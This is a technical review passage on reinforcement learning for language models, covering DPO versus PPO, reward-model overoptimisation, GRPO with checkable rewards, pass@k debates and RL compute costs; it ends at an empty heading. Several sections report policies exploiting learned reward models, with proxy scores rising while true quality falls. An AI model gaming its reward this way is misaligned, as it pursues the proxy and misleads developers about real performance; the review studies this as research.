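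where $s_\theta(y)$ stands in for the reward of answer $y$. Training therefore needs only a fixed set of comparisons. In the moon-landing example with $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of answer A rose from 0.2 to 0.53 at the optimum, and that of B fell from 0.3 to 0.29. The score $s_\theta$ is then 0.5 higher for A than for B, which equals the gap between their rewards of 1 and 0.5.

AlpacaFarm compared DPO and PPO under well-matched conditions. Both started from the same SFT model, used the same simulated comparisons, and reached 46.8%. DPO took under three hours on four GPUs and PPO under two hours on eight, so they used about the same amount of compute. Dubois and colleagues did not test DPO with human feedback, where PPO did best. They also reversed a quarter of the simulated choices at random to imitate human inconsistency, which may have hurt PPO more because it relies on the reward model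 to score new answers.

Other comparisons have given different results. Sharma and colleagues gained 14.4 points with DPO on Mistral 7B but at most 3.4 with PPO. They attributed this to limited compute, since with PPO they could train only a small add-on to the weights and tried few settings. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report in *Does RLHF Scale?* that a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues found significant advantages for PPO. Swamy and colleagues' online version of DPO, trained on fresh samples, also beat the offline version. DPO can evidently match PPO in some settings, but training on fixed data probably hurts its performance when the reward model is good.

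### When the reward model stops being a guide

Stiennon and colleagues had found that summaries get worse when a policy is optimised too far against its reward model, but measuring this with human labellers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

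The gold score rose and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model continued to rise. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The curves followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for PPO. The coefficient $b$ measures how quickly the reward model's errors take over. For PPO, the same $a$ fitted reward models of every size, so larger ones did better because they had a smaller $b$.

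The amount of data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance. Larger models did not need noticeably less data to get past this point, though Gao and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's internal findings disagreed. At least in this setting, a developer with too little feedback could wrongly conclude that its model was too small to benefit from RL.

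A KL penalty gave no protection beyond that of stopping early. It held the policy back, but at any given distance from the start the gold score was the same with or without it. (The researchers caution that this could depend on their training settings.)

AlpacaFarm reproduced the rise and fall in PPO's win rate using feedback from real people, with the peak after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. Inconsistent feedback seems to be a major cause. Training on simulated judges with partly randomised choices led to the same decline, but training on the consistent choices of a single GPT-4 prompt did not. When people judged the models, PPO trained on the noisy feedback won 43% of comparisons, no better than SFT, and PPO trained on the consistent feedback won 50%. A failed RL run may therefore be due more to the quality of the labels than to the method or the size of the model.

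Later work connects the amount of feedback to the most that any training could gain from it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, that the average gain in true quality is at most

$$s \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term reflects the fact that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $s\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by just under 40%. Once $K$ reaches the logarithm, further optimisation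 brings no improvement and risks exploiting errors. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the square-root-logarithm pattern closely, though they used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers instead of PPO.

### Larger policies, smaller gains

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model, the opposite of what we would expect if RL needed a large model to work. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than their 1.2-billion-parameter one but improved less, whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors more than the smaller one, and both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

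Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, saw the same pattern when they applied RLHF to much larger policies, of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, coding and science fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gains also shrank with policy size under a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so having a policy larger than the reward model does not fully explain the decline.

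These results are evidence against the idea that RL only becomes effective above a certain model size, at least between 1.2 and 200 billion parameters. They don't show that RL works worse on large models in general. A model that already answers most questions correctly has less room to improve, and each further point can be harder to gain. Anthropic had found roughly equal gains at every model size using preference scores, which are less affected by this problem. Hou and colleagues also mainly measured reasoning rather than instruction following, so the smaller gains on larger models may not carry over to what users prefer.

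Spending more on the training itself brought limited returns in their experiments:

| Average over five benchmarks, 9-billion-parameter policy | Score |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 50.7 |
| PPO, 9B reward model, 4 samples per prompt | 52.3 |
| PPO, 9B reward model, 16 samples per prompt | 53.0 |
| PPO, 32B reward model, 4 samples per prompt | 53.5 |
| PPO, 32B reward model, 16 samples per prompt | 53.6 |

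The larger reward model helped on reasoning, but the smaller one did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat. Adding training prompts also helped little. The team had over 200,000 prompts, and the reward rose throughout training, but benchmark scores levelled off early. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when its researchers increased the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the decline to a scarcity of good prompts.

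Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF does not scale as well as pretraining, and they suspect inaccurate reward models are one cause. Their results support this suspicion. Scores rose considerably more when the reward model picked the best of several samples than when PPO trained the policy against it, so the policy could already produce good answers. In mathematics and programming, a developer can avoid the inaccuracy by checking the final answer or running the code.

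## Rewards that can be checked, and how capable a model must be to learn from them

A verifiable reward is a score that comes from checking a final answer or running code against tests, and RL that uses one needs no reward model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was among the first large-scale uses of RL for reasoning, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential", and most of the experiments below use R1's methods.

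A verifiable reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This makes the reward hard to exploit, but a weak model that never solves a problem always scores 0, so RL has no success to reinforce. In the experiments, whether RL works depends on how often the model already succeeds, and parameter count is a poor guide to that.

### Training without a reward model

To test how much a model could learn from checkable rewards alone, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining, skipping SFT. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as the sum of two rule-based scores, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in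 large-scale RL, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of compute.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no demonstration had shown it how. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

The base model may have picked up some of these habits in pretraining. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that was released a month before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's text. After about 10,000 RL updates,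 it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently improve reasoning without text from earlier reasoning models, though this small model scored far below R1-Zero.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and people found its reasoning hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL. Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage, including on IF-Eval, which measures how often a model obeys constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.

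| | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after RL aimed at reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after RL on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RL aimed at reasoning added 15 points on AIME but only 0.3 on IF-Eval. The model trained on a few thousand demonstrations followed constraints far better than R1-Zero, which had seen none. The final RL stage did help with general requests, but the reward for those came from a learned model, trained on comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model. Guo and colleagues used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they found that longer training could lead the policy to exploit it. R1 is therefore strong evidence for RL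 with verifiable rewards on reasoning, but little evidence for it on ordinary instruction following, where DeepSeek still relied on demonstrations and preferences.

### When a group of answers teaches nothing

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simplified form of PPO. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

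$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Each answer with the rarer result in its group gets a larger weight. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong answer gets −2.65.

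GRPO uses the group average in place of PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. The value model has to estimate how good partial answers are, which is especially hard when the policy may later revise what it has written. GRPO's advantage is mostly convenience. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

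If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model can't yet solve, where it most needs to improve, therefore contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. (When the reward also includes points for format, as R1-Zero's did, a group of wrong answers can still teach the model to format its answers.)

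If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G.$$

The table compares this with SFT, using the simplified model from the moon-landing example, in which SFT raises the logit of the demonstrated answer by $1 - p$.

| Chance that an answer is right | Informative groups, G = 8 | Informative groups, G = 16 | SFT update to the right answer's logit |
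|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | +0.999 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | +0.99 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% | +0.5 |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has to write about 1,000 answers, in groups of eight, to get one informative group. SFT makes its largest update in this situation.

The probability falls gradually, so the formula implies no sharp cutoff, and it applies to each problem separately. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, about a third of its groups of eight are informative. If it solves a tenth of the problems half the time and the rest never, its average is still 5%, but only about a tenth of its groups are informative. Easier training problems can therefore make RL work on a model that learns nothing from hard ones. Problems that are too easy also waste samples, because the formula gives the same probability for a 99%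 success rate as for 1%.

Learned reward models largely avoid this difficulty because they give almost every answer a different score. Even when all eight answers are bad, one usually scores higher than the rest, and RL can move the model towards it. This is probably one reason RLHF improved people's ratings of models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters in the InstructGPT and AlpacaFarm experiments, whereas RL with verifiable rewards has sometimes failed on models at least as large.

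### Models that failed to learn

DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, according to the supplement. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra text to reason better. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek recommends using sufficiently large models when testing RL without prior SFT.

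Given the Qwen2-Math-7B result, a threshold between 16 and 32 billion parameters is hard to defend as the explanation. That model was no larger than the smaller of the two that failed, but its developer had specialised it in mathematics, so it could probably solve more of the training problems from the start. AIME is also so difficult that a small model could improve on easier problems without raising its AIME score.

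DeepSeek also compared RL with distillation by training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science, and the other with SFT on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The SFT copy is the distilled model that scored 72.6% in the comparison with *LIMO*.

| | After RL | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
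| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

This fits the group calculation. Through RL, the 32-billion-parameter model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, but it can also learn to solve harder ones from R1's answers. The comparison suggests that a developer with several models to train should run RL on the strongest and distil the result into the others. It doesn't show that copying can replace RL, because R1 had acquired much of its skill through RL, as text-davinci-003 had before Alpaca was trained on its outputs. DeepSeek expected further RL to improve the distilled models substantially, but left that to other researchers.

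Yu, He and colleagues (2025) made a more direct test in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, comparing SFT with RL on each of four Qwen models that take images as well as text. They trained the models on reasoning problems from a common source and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. For RL they used GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples other groups in their place.

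| Average accuracy (%) | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models and lost to it on the strongest. The results tracked the models' initial ability more closely than their size, since the newer 3-billion-parameter model started out ahead of the older 7-billion-parameter one. Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lack of useful signal when a weak model gets nearly every answer wrong.

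The results for the 2-billion-parameter model support this explanation best. DAPO alone raised the model's score by 0.7 points, but DAPO after SFT added 5 points to the SFT score. The demonstrations apparently brought enough problems within the model's reach for RL to work. DAPO's result without SFT counts slightly against the explanation, though, because DAPO replaces the empty groups and still did no better than GRPO on this model.

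The reversal on the strongest model has another likely cause. The researchers took their demonstrations from the outputs of two larger or stronger models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also the strongest student. SFT therefore trained that student partly on its own filtered answers, which gave it less to learn than the others. SFT's gain fell from 8.1 points on the 3-billion-parameter model to 4.7 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while GRPO's fell from 6.3 to 5.3. RL overtook SFT because SFT's gain shrank more, not because RL became more effective as the models got better.

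Yu and colleagues also found that SFT on 2,000 examples could match RL on 20,000, and that a rising reward didn't always mean better reasoning. In two GRPO runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy on one benchmark fell. A reward that a program can check is harder to exploit than a learned one, but it covers only the training problems.

### When the model supplies its own answer key

The clearest example of RL collapsing on a small model comes from methods that have no correct answers to check against. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods, TTRL and Intuitor, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. TTRL samples many answers and rewards those that agree with the most common one. Intuitor rewards the model for being confident.

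| Score on MATH-500 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.4 | 3.8 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 33.8 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| TTRL (majority vote) | 0.0 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 73.6 |
| Intuitor (confidence) | 20.8 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 72.2 |

Training on majority votes ruined the smallest model, but for the others it worked almost as well as training with an answer key. It requires a much more capable base model than ordinary GRPO does. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, most groups of eight contain a correct answer that training with an answer key can reinforce, but training on the majority vote usually reinforces the mistake. Roy and colleagues found that early in training, groups from the 0.5-billion-parameter model often contained no correct answers, so the vote in those groups had to be wrong.

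This threshold applies to label-free RL. When trained with correct answers, even the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on MATH-500, although its scores on GSM8K and GPQA fell slightly. Easier problems also helped when there was no answer key. The same model reached 32.8 when the researchers ordered the problems from easy to hard, added more problems of known difficulty and ignored groups in which no two answers agreed.

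A single score can be misleading about whether a model is ready for RL. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored only 3.8% on MATH-500 but 55.3% on the school problems of GSM8K, so it could clearly do some mathematics. It may have failed on MATH-500 mainly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form, which RL can fix quickly.

*Mirage or Method?* extends this point to other surprising results. Some experiments had found that RL works with only one training problem, with inaccurate rewards, or with only wrong answers. *Mirage or Method?* reports that many of these results appear only when the base model can already solve the test problems within several attempts. On harder tasks, models learn little from these unusual methods, while standard RL still works. If such a method fails on a weak model, that is therefore little evidence about whether RL with accurate rewards would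 work.

### Ability without size

RL can substantially improve a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that parameter count does not set the threshold for learning from it. *JustRL* applied plain GRPO to two models of this size, with groups of eight responses and the same settings throughout training. Their average scores over nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% and from 56.7% to 64.3%.

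Both models had already been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. One was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of Qwen, and the other was OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. The DeepSeek model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 before *JustRL* began, about twice the starting score of R1-Zero's 671-billion-parameter base model. SFT had brought both models into the range where groups are informative, though *JustRL* estimates that about half of all groups for such a model are still uniformly right or wrong.

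In the same research, adding a penalty for overlong answers, a common technique, lowered the final AIME score from about 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered it to 45%. A team that had started with those settings might have blamed part of the shortfall on the model's size, which is another reason to interpret failed runs carefully.

A small model can also be prepared for RL without distillation. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied RL directly to them. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Such a low starting accuracy can still give RL something to learn from. If each problem had a 2% chance of success, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would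 include a correct answer and so be informative.

With a model this weak, results also depend on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all when only the seed changed, and the figures above exclude those runs. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did better than SFT alone on a single attempt and about as well as SFT followed by RL. In that comparison, SFT used one worked solution per problem. When it used all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem, SFT followed by RL was best on a single attempt, and SFT alone was best with 8 or 32 attempts.

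Direct RL was less effective on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and the same pretraining text. It scored higher both before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the small model. The other was to keep the model at 1 billion parameters and add 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining. RL then brought a much larger improvement and matched SFT.

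This is the best evidence that the content of the pretraining data matters more than model size, because the researchers controlled all of that data. However, it covers only one subject and two model sizes, and the fourfold difference in parameters between them is much smaller than the gap between either model and R1-Zero's base. Larger models also learn more from the same text, so size still helps indirectly. In these experiments, the base model's success rate over several attempts predicted how well it would do after RL, so developers can cheaply test a model before paying to train it.

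Bansal and colleagues found that larger groups made no difference to the final result, although the formula implies that they should also help, because more of them would be informative. This is probably because they trained every run until it stopped improving, so even runs with small groups were long enough to include rare successes.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes does already, it may never teach it anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, they estimate it for each problem as

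$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ samples includes a correct one.

A model's pass@1 can improve while its pass@$k$ falls at large $k$. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 10.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

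Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a version of the same model that another group had trained with RL solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, which suggests that RL had selected them from what the base model could already write. Switching to other RL algorithms made little difference, but a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base at every value of $k$.

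With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck, despite bad reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, gave the same overall pattern.

The results don't make RL less useful, because someone who asks a question normally gets one answer, and RL nearly tripled the chance that it was right. "Ability" is also a matter of degree, because any model that gives every text some probability would solve every problem with enough attempts. A correct answer that appears once in 256 samples counts as an ability only for someone who can generate that many samples and recognise the right one.

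Bansal and colleagues disagree that RL inherently narrows a model. When they applied RL directly to their pretraining checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. When they applied it after SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell, so they attribute the narrowing to SFT. This can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their math experiments. The two teams also measured at different values of $k$. Raising the success rate per attempt on a problem from 1% to 10% increases its pass@32 from 28% to 97%, so a gain at 32 attempts could come entirely from solutions that the base model already produced occasionally.

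Cai and colleagues accept that standard RL has this limit and try to raise it with a few demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they find problems that the model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then run GRPO on a wider set. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while standard RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases where a base model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable.

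Some of that gain may have come from fixing how the models answered. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 for one of the five, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. DeepSeek reported 50.4% for another distilled model of that size. Such a low starting score suggests that the test cut answers short or that the scoring failed to extract them. If answers were cut short, a model that learned to finish in time would appear to have learned to solve new problems.

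The effects of standard RL also varied widely between models in these tests. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Cai and colleagues cite other work, including the ProRL method, in which longer and more carefully controlled RL extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and left open whether more training would have changed their result.

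## What reinforcement learning costs and what more compute buys

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than 10,000 steps, which few other teams can afford on a model of that size. Until 2025, RL used only a small fraction of the compute of pretraining, though often many times as much as SFT. Leading developers have since raised that fraction steeply. In published experiments, scores rise smoothly with RL compute, with no minimum scale at which RL starts to work. But each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute, and researchers disagree about how soon that makes RL too expensive.

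### Where the compute goes

Training a model on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to predict the token and four to calculate the weight changes. This is nearly all the compute SFT uses. PPO needs another two operations for the policy to generate the token, two each for the frozen reference and the reward model to process it, and eight for the value model, two for its estimate and six for its own training. If all four networks are the same size and training uses each answer once, the total is about 20 operations per parameter, a little over three times as many as SFT. GRPO has no value model, and with a program as the scorer, its total is about 10.

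The number and length of the answers affect compute far more. SFT on one 500-token demonstration takes about 3,000 operations per parameter. GRPO with sixteen 500-token answers to the same prompt takes 80,000. With sixteen reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, GRPO takes 1.6 million, over 500 times as many as SFT.

RL also takes longer than one would expect from these counts. A GPU can process all the tokens of a demonstration at once because the text already exists, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. For each token, it often spends longer fetching the model's weights from memory than computing with them. GPUs that finish their answers early may also sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is done.

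Scoring can also take a lot of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that checking only the outcome takes little compute but gives the policy little to learn from, while models that score intermediate reasoning take extra compute to run. Testing adds to the total. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, a model learning to search over several turns takes about 50 seconds per training step and about 68 minutes per full validation pass. The guide also warns that the first one to three runs will fail, and advises adding 20% to 30% to the budget for them.

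### One score against several hundred tokens

All this computing yields very little information per answer. Toby Ord compares RL with pretraining on this measure in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of that, so each new token provides only about 3 bits. If the tokens of a demonstration are about as hard to predict, a 300-token demonstration contains about 900 bits.

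A pass/fail score on an answer that succeeds with probability $p$ contains, on average,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a 50% success rate and 0.08 bits at either 1% or 99%. Human rankings do a little better: putting four answers in order gives at most 4.6 bits and ordering nine gives at most 18.5, so an InstructGPT labeller's ranking still held far less than a written answer of ordinary length.

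Reinforcement learning provides less information per unit of compute than pretraining, and the gap widens as answers get longer. With reasoning traces of more than 10,000 tokens, a pass/fail score provides less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. For agents working on tasks that take a million tokens, Ord estimates that the information per unit of compute is roughly a millionth of what pretraining provides.

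Ord warns that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less. Graded rewards could also supply more than one bit. The bits differ in value too, because much of the information in a text concerns its exact wording, while a score is always about success.

The last point is important for instruction following. Vergara-Browne and colleagues greatly improved a base model's performance in mathematics with a program of only 4,358 bits. If a change in behaviour takes so little information, a few thousand informative scores could in principle supply it, though they would supply far too little to teach a model a large body of new facts.

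### From under 2% of pretraining to parity

For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for SFT and 60 for PPO-ptx, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) RL therefore used about 12 times as much compute as SFT but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. The PPO-ptx figure overstates the compute needed for RL alone, because it includes extra training on pretraining text. These figures exclude human labelling. At a smaller scale, AlpacaFarm's PPO run reached its best result in under 16 GPU-hours, so RL can improve people's ratings of a model without much compute.

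DeepSeek's models show how fast spending grew after that. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), SFT and RL together took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that R1-Zero, which started from the same base model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of pretraining. That comes to $200,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes for V3. Lambert gives 147,000 GPU-hours for R1. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The paper attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks to too little spending on post-training.

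American companies have disclosed less. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes using ten times more training compute for o3 than before, without giving an absolute figure. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with smooth gains over more than ten times the compute of earlier runs. xAI didn't say whether "pretraining scale" meant equal GPU time or an equal number of operations. The two could differ severalfold, because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text.

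| Model | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B (2022) | PPO-ptx | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | SFT and RL | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | RL | about 5% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL | "at pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | all post-training | over 10% |

Nearly all of the growth came from reasoning and agent tasks with checkable rewards, so it is weak evidence of how much RL a model needs to follow ordinary instructions.

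### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what extra RL compute buys. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, held back 1,000 problems, and measured the pass rate on these every 100 steps. If $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ the pass rate after compute $C$, the results fitted

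$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that training approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate climbs.

| Compute used | Share of the total gain, B = 1 | Share of the total gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 9% | 1% |
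| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% | 50% |
| Three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 75% | 90% |
| Ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 91% | 99% |

With $B = 2$, the curve is very shallow at first but has no threshold. A team that stopped at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ would see almost no improvement and might wrongly conclude that RL needs some minimum scale.

The formula is mainly useful for predicting how longer runs will score. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and scores closely followed the forecast when they continued to 100,000. A forecast for a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitted to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours, stayed accurate up to 45,000. Developers can therefore compare methods on shorter runs and use the best one for the largest run. The shorter runs still need a fair amount of compute, because the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where scores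 are less regular.

Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. The clearest example of the first kind was using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL updates depend on the ratio between the two. Replacing DAPO's loss with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling substantially, as did larger batches and longer answers. How the loss was averaged and the advantages normalised mostly affected speed, as did letting the generators keep producing answers while the trainers updated the weights.

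Short tests can pick the wrong method, because small batches and short answers did better early on and worse later. When the researchers combined their preferred settings into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar performance ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Three identical runs varied by about 0.02, so differences that small can't be distinguished from random variation.

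RL reached a higher maximum performance with the larger model. The mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using a sixth as much RL compute.

### Larger models learn more per operation

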